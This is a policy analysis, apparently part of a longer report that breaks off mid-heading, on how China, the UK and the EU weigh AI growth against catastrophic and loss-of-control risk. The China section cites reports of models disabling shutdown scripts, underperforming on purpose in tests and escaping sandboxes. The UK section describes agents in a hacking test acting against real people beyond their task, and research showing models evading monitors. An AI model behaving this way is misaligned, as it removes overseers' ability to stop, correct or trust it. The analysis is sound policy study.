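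Xi Jinping stressed both self-reliance and safety when he spoke to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, in April 2025. He said China must rely on itself in AI and mobilise the whole nation's resources to master high-end chips and basic software. He also said AI brought risks China had never faced before, and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

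Xi repeated that list of safeguards to foreign guests in Shanghai in July 2026, and added that AI must always remain under human control. Two months later, a Chinese standards committee copied his sentence almost word for word into its guidance for developers. Chinese officials routinely reuse a leader's phrases, so the repetition is poor evidence that each official is worried. It does mean that the leadership approves of the phrase and that Xi did not reserve it for foreigners.

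His remarks on competition changed more with the audience. In Shanghai he said that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo. Domestic commentary is more competitive. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, writes that every major country treats AI as a commanding height to capture, and reports with evident satisfaction that three Chinese companies have narrowed the gap with American ones. Zhou stresses that they did so with open-weight models, which cost users a fraction of the price of comparable closed American models. Zhou frames AI as a race but also recommends cooperation, and the article is commentary, not policy.

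Wanting self-reliance at home is consistent with wanting open trade abroad. A country that fears losing its suppliers has reason to develop its own chips and to object to export controls in the meantime. But foreign governments that read only China's diplomatic texts would underestimate how much it wants to lead in AI.

### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

China's most detailed account of AI's dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which advises Chinese companies. A cybersecurity standards committee known as TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, oversees the work. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), a post by the regulator's social media account, Cyberspace China, presents the series as a way of carrying out Xi's 2023 Initiative, which was written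 for foreign governments.

TC260 already warned in the 2024 version that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. But it placed this warning among the ethical risks at the end of a long list, and described it as a risk for the future.

In 2025 TC260 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles, alongside trustworthy use. Sheehan and Singer (2025) compared the framework's two versions for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They found growing concern over loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They consider TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and read version 2.0 as a guide to how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

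By September 2026 the committee could point to things that had happened. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour cites industry reports of three kinds:

- Models that users told to shut down kept working, for instance by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Models that noticed they were being tested performed worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, to get a better result from the evaluation.
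- Models that wanted a higher test score broke out of their isolated environment and into real systems outside.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, interrupt it or trust its test results. Ministers meeting in Seoul had warned of much the same behaviour in 2024, but China did not join the warning.

In the preface to version 3.0, the committee writes that AI has begun to improve itself in a way that speeds up its development, and that people should watch for the possibility that its pace and direction will exceed what humans can predict and control. The committee also wants China to study common norms for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, and lists threats to human survival among the risks that call for timely action. No White House text from 2025 or 2026 goes as far on loss of control, except perhaps the accord that companies signed in September.

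In *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), the state broadcaster CCTV News asked the legal scholar Wen Yuheng what had changed between versions. Wen pointed to agents, because AI that carries out tasks can do damage in the physical world, while AI that only answers questions mostly cannot. Version 3.0 has separate sections for agents and for AI in robots, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

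The framework is voluntary guidance. Wen argued that it still has some force, since regulators can use it to judge companies and customers may prefer companies that comply. That is plausible in a country where regulators have a great deal of discretion. A Chinese company might take a voluntary standard from a body under the internet regulator more seriously than an American company would take a voluntary federal one. Still, regulators need specific criteria to judge compliance, and a general principle against loss of control does not specify when a developer should stop training.

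Under the framework's principles, promoting innovation is the "first priority", but the same sentence makes preventing safety risks the starting point and end goal of governance, so an official could cite it in support of either aim. For new technologies, TC260 recommends a tolerant approach with room for trial and error, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment under supervision.

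TC260's list of risks includes one entry with a more obvious political reason behind it. Under the safety of computing infrastructure, it lists "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. This is a real risk, because losing a supplier can harm a hospital that depends on it, but it differs in kind from a model that resists being switched off. Putting both under "safety" lets China object to American policy in the same document where it warns about loss of control.

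China has stricter rules for some other risks. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding measures on content, data and users' rights, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Sheehan and Singer note the Party's unwavering focus on information content. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the government is also turning its principles into rules for AI agents, which are meant to leave decisions with the user. Beijing can clearly make developers do things they would rather not do, but so far it has used that power much more to regulate models' output than to reduce the risk that models escape human control.

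### The turn of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. These standards could apply during training, as the White House accord does.

The promise of faster legislation contrasts with the State Council's legislative plans, which included a draft AI law in 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Officials preferred narrower rules that they could change quickly. The planning agency's interest in safety standards is notable because its main job is economic growth, but it may also want a predictable market for Chinese AI.

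A stronger warning followed on 16 November in Qiushi, the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival. The article added that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone.

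Qiushi is a twice-monthly journal that the Party uses to publish Xi's speeches and explain its thinking to officials. An essay there ranks well below a speech by Xi or a State Council directive, and officials are not bound by it. But Qiushi's editors work for the leadership and are very unlikely to print a claim about human extinction that the leadership thought absurd. Once such an essay appears, an official or a professor can raise the subject with less fear of sounding eccentric. The essay gives no title or employer for its author, and the name may be a pen name, so it is hard to tell which part of the Party, if any, was behind it.

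Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called Qing Yuan's essay the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post says that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down.

In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, which could describe any period of rapid progress. On that reading, Qing Yuan has not endorsed the theory of runaway self-improvement. The words about human survival are much less ambiguous, although Qing Yuan hedges them with "could even".

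The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which creates a similar problem in every Chinese text on the subject. A promise of *anquan* can refer to a model that obeys its operators, a network that keeps out hackers or a state that stays in power. The "AI safety" framework, for example, comes from a cybersecurity committee. Translators have to choose one English word, and choosing "safety" can make a text sound closer to Western worries about loss of control than it is.

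Qing Yuan's proposals are far milder than the warning. Qing Yuan calls for more research on detecting risks, red lines, and flexible rules that let each country choose its own approach. Qing Yuan also argues that a broad agreement is out of reach for now, so governments should begin with less sensitive topics, such as climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and public services. Cooperation on these topics might build trust, but it would take a long time to extend to frontier models. By Qing Yuan's own account, AI improves faster than governments can negotiate, which is a reason to start with frontier models instead.

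In the rest of the essay, Qing Yuan repeats familiar complaints that "individual countries" stretch the idea of national security, repeatedly impose export controls and form small groups outside the UN. Qing Yuan also complains that too many forums now compete to govern AI, even though the essay has just praised China for founding a new one.

On 27 November the journal's website ran a shorter version, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). It reprints the essay's opening, including the sentence about human survival, but leaves out the later attack on export controls. The editors probably meant it only as an introduction to the full text, which they link to. But they kept the warning about survival, though they had 11 days to drop it if anyone senior had objected.

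### Diplomacy or real concern?

Outside observers disagree about why China talks about shared AI risk. Some see it mainly as diplomacy, meant to win influence in developing countries and strengthen the case against export controls. Others think worry about catastrophe now influences Chinese policy. China's leaders could have both motives, and the effect on the shared risk depends on whether they would give something up to reduce it.

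In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu describes the 2025 Action Plan, under the name of the 2023 Initiative, as globalist in rhetoric but designed to legitimize China's state-led approach abroad and establish China as a rule-maker. Much of the record supports this diplomatic explanation. China released the 2023 Initiative one day after new chip controls, and the 2025 plan three days after the American plan. The Qiushi essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump. Chen Zhimin's article for a domestic audience openly discusses how China can lead global governance.

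Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments prepare such texts for months and usually publish them around big meetings. The Belt and Road Forum and the Shanghai conference had fixed dates, which can explain the timing without a sudden American announcement.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on the condition that American companies keep their lead over Chinese ones. China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chen Qingrui (2026) reported the exchange for Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. It was reasonable to reject a deal that would keep China permanently behind, but a government that was very frightened of AI might have proposed a fairer one, such as an equal slowdown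 on both sides. Guo did not do so in the remarks Chen quotes.

In the same article, Chen Qingrui argues that the shared risks would remain even if one country won the race. This is correct if the danger is loss of control, but it also suits China, which is in second place, because the United States would give up more if both sides stopped racing. So Chinese arguments against racing can be both sincere and self-serving, and serving China's interests does not make them false.

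The evidence that China is really concerned about catastrophe is mostly in its domestic and technical texts. The 2025 Action Plan, the most polished of the diplomatic documents, does not mention catastrophe, while the safety frameworks became more specific each year and the gravest warning appeared in a Chinese-language journal for Party officials. This is the best argument that the concern is more than diplomacy, because talk of catastrophe meant only for foreigners should be most vivid in the diplomatic documents. One weakness is that TC260 publishes its framework with a full English version in the same document, so it must expect foreigners to read it.

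It is also unclear how warnings about AI's dangers would help China get chips. A US official who believed that frontier AI threatened human survival would have one more reason to limit the computing power China can buy. Someone whose only aim was to end export controls would do better to describe AI as an ordinary, useful technology. The warnings would make more sense as a tactic to slow the leading American AI developers, but Beijing would then probably ask for a slowdown, and Qing Yuan did not ask for one.

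Chinese media have also published calls for restraint. In *Miailhe: If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (2026), an interview in The Paper that a Party youth newspaper reprinted on its website, the French policy expert Nicolas Miailhe says that the race must slow and that China and the United States should agree on common red lines for loss of control and misuse. He also praises Framework 3.0, which may have helped get the interview published. In the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Thorbecke writes that Chinese researchers and policymakers have also acknowledged the risks.

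China's concern about AI risk may be real but not very deep. Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Yet CNA's report of the same title (2026) says they largely regard AI as powerful but governable. That attitude would explain why the framework lists threats to human survival and still puts innovation first, since officials who expect to keep control with good monitoring and quick responses have little reason to slow development.

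Part of China's concern is about foreign models. ChinaTechNews reports that State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for stronger AI security, and that the authorities worry about closed American models with advanced hacking capabilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos. The American Action Plan, in turn, attributes much of the danger to China. Fear of Mythos gives China a reason to build defences and perhaps an equivalent model, so it can speed up development as easily as restrain it.

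Chinese companies are pursuing what the framework warns about. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Because the guidance is voluntary, each company decides for itself how to reconcile such plans with the September warning.

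Concern about losing control of AI has probably entered Chinese policy as a subject that experts study and leaders approve of mentioning, but it has not yet visibly changed how much risk the government accepts to develop AI. The diplomatic motive accounts well for the emphasis on access and the attacks on export controls, but it does not explain the technical detail in the frameworks or the warning in Qiushi.

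This judgement has to rest on what Beijing publishes. Trump explained in public why he called off his order in May 2026, whereas Chinese leaders debate such choices in private and the Party decides which conclusions to release. They may have rejected strict limits on frontier models, or imposed some on Chinese laboratories without announcing them. The laws and standards promised in November should be better evidence than another essay, especially if they specify who has the authority to stop a training run.

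## How has the United Kingdom's emphasis changed since it hosted the first summit?

British ministers favoured growth and light regulation in March 2023, turned to catastrophic risk within months, and put growth first again in January 2025. By October 2026 they were describing loss of control as a danger that the law might have to cover. Britain's institute for testing frontier models, the first set up by any government, studied that danger throughout. No British official has the authority to stop a training run, and the government has still not introduced the law on frontier models that the Labour Party promised in 2024.

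### From light regulation to frontier risk

Before it hosted the summit, the United Kingdom already aimed to lead in AI. In 2021 a Conservative government published a ten-year strategy to "make Britain a global AI superpower" (Taylor Wessing, 2023). On 29 March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Its first objective was to drive growth and prosperity by making innovation easier and reducing regulatory uncertainty, and its second was public trust in AI (National Law Review, *UK Government Publishes AI White Paper*, 2023). In the *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, Donelan (2023) presented AI to the House of Commons as a source of "stronger growth, better jobs, and bold new discoveries".

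Ministers planned no AI-specific law and wanted existing regulators to apply common principles in their own fields. This works reasonably well for a diagnostic tool or a lending algorithm, because hospitals and banks already have regulators, but less well for a frontier model, which doesn't belong to a single field and could cause harm inside the developer's laboratory before any hospital or bank buys it.

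In April 2023 the UK government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. That October, shortly before the Bletchley summit, officials published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, which covered misuse and loss of control. They wrote that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, but that many considered it a real possibility and thought it could be permanent and catastrophic. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. In its later response to the white paper consultation, the government said its research reports had laid the groundwork for international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety.

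The frontier work supplemented the white paper's approach. Britain now had a body that could find out whether a model was dangerous, but still had no regulator that could act on the findings.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025

After winning the July 2024 election, Labour asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, for a plan to get more growth out of AI. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains his 50 recommendations. The plan is formally an independent report, so the official policy is in the government's response, published the same day, 13 January. Ministers agreed to 47 of the recommendations outright. In a foreword, Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote that "this race is speeding up" and promised to make Britain an AI superpower.

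The main commitments were:

- **Computing power.** The government would expand the public computing resource for researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. Clifford expected each pound to buy eight times as much computing by then, so the bill would grow far less than twentyfold.
- **Growth zones.** Data centres would get faster planning approval and better access to power in designated areas. The first would be at Culham, in Oxfordshire, starting at 100 megawatts with plans for 500.
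- **National champions.** A new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would support British companies at the frontier with investment, data, computing power and help in recruiting from abroad. In return the state would seek a share of the profits and some influence over how those companies govern their AI.

Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", partly because the countries that build these systems will decide what values they reflect, "including their approach to safety". Biden's officials had made a similar argument three months earlier, but the argument is weaker for Britain, which would first have to reach the frontier. Clifford expected the computing power used to train frontier models to grow about 10,000-fold between 2024 and 2029. A public computing resource that grows twentyfold will help universities and start-ups, but it will not produce a rival to OpenAI, so Britain's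 hope of influencing those values depends on private companies that mostly do not exist yet.

The plan also weighs the two aims more openly than most official texts do. Clifford judges that the risks of underinvesting "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite". He argues that Britain will still benefit from today's AI if progress slows, and that a country without a stake in AI will have no say if progress continues. He does not consider the possibility that rapid progress ends in a disaster that faster investment helped cause. This omission matters less in a British plan than it would in an American one, because British spending barely affects how fast frontier AI advances.

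On safety, Clifford asked the government to keep funding the institute and to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He said "a top priority" of any regulation should be to preserve the trust and collaboration the institute had built with developers. Neither Clifford nor the ministers described a catastrophe, although the ministers referred to "critical risks" from the next generation of models. They promised to consult by spring 2025 on a law that would address those risks and give the institute a statutory basis.

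### From "safety" to "security"

A month later Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, and three days after that summit ended, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, specifies what the institute would no longer cover: "It will not focus on bias or freedom of speech." It also adds several things:

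- a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse among its first subjects
- work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks of frontier AI
- an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, negotiated by the new Sovereign AI unit.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. By contrast, eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the original mandate. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) described the government as turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that these systems carry their own security risks.

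The critics were right that the mandate had narrowed. In 2023 ministers had said the institute would look at everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. But bias and free speech are not catastrophic risks, so dropping them left the institute more time for the gravest dangers. The press release's omission of loss of control was more worrying. All of its examples involve misuse, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks or fraud.

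Kyle corrected this ten days later in a written statement to Parliament, which the government also published in the House of Lords (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Citing the International AI Safety Report, he said that risks might come not only from malicious actors but "from the models themselves", and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). His statement thus included a risk that the US Commerce Department left out when it renamed its own institute that June, though it had a far smaller audience than a speech in Munich.

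### Did Britain give up on catastrophic risk?

The institute's publications show its priorities better than its name does. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on research on more than 30 frontier systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists autonomous behaviour among the report's main subjects, alongside cyber security, biology and chemistry. In May 2026 the institute published another report, introduced in its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, on how people might lose the ability to audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. Its researchers interviewed 25 experts for the report.

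The institute then had an accident of its own during a hacking test in which it had given AI agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools. Its staff admitted in August that in a few runs the agents "took sustained action against real people beyond the remit of their task". They paused their riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and redesigned some of them. By 1 October they could resume most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

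The clearest evidence came on 2 December, when *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported on how easily someone can catch a frontier model doing something undesirable. Developers commonly have a second AI model read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and block anything harmful. This works only if the actions or the reasoning reveal what the agent is doing. Tests before models' release showed that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

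The institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models that testers told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes also evaded a monitor more often if it saw only their actions. These results concern what models can do under instruction, and do not show that models are hiding anything in ordinary use, only that people would find it harder to notice. Taylor and colleagues also wrote that "alignment is not solved", a plainer statement about loss of control than anything in the four summit texts.

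The UK government is unlikely to have given up on catastrophic risk, since it pays for this research and lets the institute publish it. The claim is more convincing as one about priorities, because growth has attracted much larger sums. The taskforce began with £100 million, and ministers left the institute's later funding to successive spending reviews. By January 2026 the government had committed £2 billion to computing power and up to £500 million to British AI companies through the Sovereign AI Unit. It also reported £68 billion of pledged investment in the year after the Action Plan, and a rise in AI computing capacity from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030.

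These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. They cover different periods, much of the £68 billion is not public money, and supercomputers cost far more than researchers. The institute's staff has also grown fast. When Hogarth took over the taskforce in June 2023, the technology department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. In October 2026 the institute had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). That is a serious team for any government, but its job is to understand the risk, and it must rely on others to reduce it.

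### The promised law on frontier models

The Conservatives said in early 2024 that every country would eventually need to legislate, once it understood the risks better. Labour went further in its manifesto that summer, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. According to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, the government had still not introduced such a law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power.

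The incidents of summer 2026 revived the subject. Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet, and on 12 October the government announced the closest thing to a new strategy that year, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Most of it is about cyber defence. Officials would extend pilots that had already used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. Ministers also said they would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to protect hospitals and utilities from new dangers, including loss of control. They would look at how to get serious incidents and near misses reported, and would prepare for emergencies involving AI agents, which could spread faster than those governments are used to.

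In the speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Narayan also compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws on child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for building expertise, but the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, while the institute's scientists see a new model only if its developer agrees.

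About a week later the government proposed a new clause for the bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This would be a large change if Parliament passed the clause and ministers used the powers. Yet *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

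In November a cross-party committee of MPs found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including no legal right to examine a model, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a deployment. The MPs valued the institute's work, but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act if it disagrees with the institute's assessment. They recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

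Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a frontier AI law on 6 December, four days after the institute's report on monitoring. He told the BBC that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. That position is hard to reconcile with the October clause, unless ministers want an inspection power to keep in reserve.

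Officials fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, and the worry has some basis. The value of that access is clear from the institute's recent finding that two OpenAI models could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. Open-weight models are a poor substitute because the institute found that two recent ones were four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber skills, which is a long time for a bank to wait for its defences.

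It is less certain whether companies would withdraw. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, which by the government's own account is the world's third-largest AI market. A law could begin by requiring only what leading developers already do voluntarily, which would give them little reason to leave. They would have more reason if the law also let an official block a release. The danger Reynolds described therefore depends a good deal on which law Parliament passes, but Reynolds ruled out even the milder one.

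Britain's position resembles that of the developing countries that put access to AI first at the UN. It has no lead over the United States or China to protect and would share the harm from their mistakes, so it ought to support limits. But it depends on American companies for the technology and for its knowledge of the dangers, and ministers are reluctant to offend them. Ministers hope to make progress through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, and the MPs want a global convention on AI safety from that year. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a convention could in principle bind both, which Britain cannot do alone, but the US government opposes anything resembling global governance.

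## How does the European Union combine rules on catastrophic risk with the pursuit of competitiveness?

The European Union already has the kind of law on frontier models that British ministers have promised since 2024. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm from their most capable models, and since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine those that don't. Meanwhile, the Commission has tried to catch up with the United States and China by spending more on AI and regulating it less. To pursue both aims, it has postponed rules on everyday uses of AI, which affect many European companies. It has kept the duties on frontier models, which apply to a handful of companies, most of them American.

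### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The term is broader than catastrophic risk because it covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) borrows the Bletchley Declaration's wording on misuse and loss of control. Recitals create no duties, but courts and officials use them to interpret the articles that do.

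The law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles and recitals, shows that the count includes later work to improve the model, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The rule is less crude than a pure count of operations, because a company can argue that its model is an exception and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable.

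The legislators wanted to reach only the most advanced models, which "a handful of companies" were developing, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Most European start-ups therefore escape the strictest duties, which Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, summarises. Developers of models with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
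- report serious incidents
- protect the model, and the machines it runs on, against attack.

A developer needs no permission to train or release a model, but the Commission has strong powers afterwards. It can demand documents, obtain access to the model for testing, order the company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to take a model off the European market, and Biden's order included no comparable power.

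The Act requires developers to consider systemic risks "at Union level", so it formally counts only harm to Europeans. This probably makes little difference for the worst dangers, because a safeguard that stops a model from helping to start a pandemic in Europe also protects people elsewhere.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, and a company could reasonably ask what "assess and reduce" means for a model that might deceive its testers. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft an answer. They spent nine months on the safety chapter, according to a statement from the chapter's chairs that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The resulting *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) came out in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it meets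 its duties under the Act.

According to CSET, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The drafters listed deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed as possible causes of loss of control. On weapons, they were concerned with models that make an attack much easier for malicious actors, or much more damaging. Ministers in Seoul had described similar dangers a year earlier but imposed no legal duty.

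The drafters also addressed what should happen when a model is too dangerous, a question the Seoul ministers had left open. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a company must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and then measure each model against that level. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may not simply carry on with development or release in the meantime. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no point at which a company must stop.

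The weakness is that each company sets its own level of acceptable risk. Suppose a developer decides to accept a model that gives a novice slight help with a known pathogen, but not one that gives substantial help. Much then depends on how it defines "substantial", and a developer in a hurry has a reason to define it narrowly. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can challenge the definition, but only if its staff understand the tests well enough to find their flaws.

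Even the safety chapter begins with the "overarching objective" of improving the functioning of the EU's internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. This is partly because the EU passed the AI Act mainly under its power to harmonise that market. European officials also believe that people will use AI more if they trust it, and on that view safety and growth seldom conflict.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief complained in July 2025 of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The signatories therefore include most of the leading Western developers, but not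 some of the companies whose open-weight models Europeans can download and run themselves.

### Catching up with the United States and China

The EU's competitiveness texts focus on a different risk, that of falling behind economically. In a September 2024 report requested by the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, called on Europe to close its innovation gap with the United States and China. He noted that about 70% of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States, and estimated that the EU needed to invest an extra €750 billion to €800 billion a year across the whole economy. Draghi called the task "an existential challenge", though AI researchers tend to use that phrase only for human extinction. He also listed the AI Act among the overlapping rules that could hold companies back.

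The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025. Most of its money came from InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced at the Paris summit. About €150 billion of this was pledged by companies and investors, so the total is a poor measure of what the EU itself is willing to pay. The plan sets aside €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, where Europeans could train very large models. The Commission also hoped to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

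In October 2025 the Commission added the Apply AI Strategy, which focuses more on adopting AI than on building it. Only 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024. The strategy directs around €1 billion to adoption in ten industries and the public sector, and encourages public bodies to choose European products. It also includes an initiative to bring European frontier developers together.

In these plans, the EU worries as much about depending on foreign AI as about falling behind in AI. If European hospitals and factories run on American models, a foreign company or government could raise the price or cut off access. This is a good reason to want some European capacity but a fairly weak reason to race to the frontier, because a hospital can manage with a year-old model.

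Neither plan says much about catastrophic risk. The AI Continent plan treats the AI Act mostly as a source of public trust and as a set of rules that companies need help following, for which it promises a help desk. If the gigafactories succeed, they would make Europe a source of the risk that the Act regulates, though the Act would at least apply to any model trained in them and put on sale.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

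In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as "high-risk" uses, the Act's term for AI that makes or informs important decisions about people or serves as a safety component. The Commission refused. That September Draghi asked for a pause in the high-risk rules alone.

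The Commission's proposal of November 2025, the Digital Omnibus, was close to what Draghi had asked for. It would affect uses such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one practical reason for delaying the rules was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The European Parliament and the member states adopted an amended version, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

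| Part of the AI Act | Start date before the Omnibus | Start date after it |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

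The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but left the duties on systemic risk unchanged. It also gave the AI Office, which enforces those duties, a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

The two sets of rules partly overlap. High-risk uses include AI that helps run electricity, water and gas networks, where a failure could harm many people. If a utility puts an agent built on a frontier model in charge of part of its grid, the developer's duties apply now, but the high-risk rules on that use do not apply until December 2027.

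### Enforcement since August 2026

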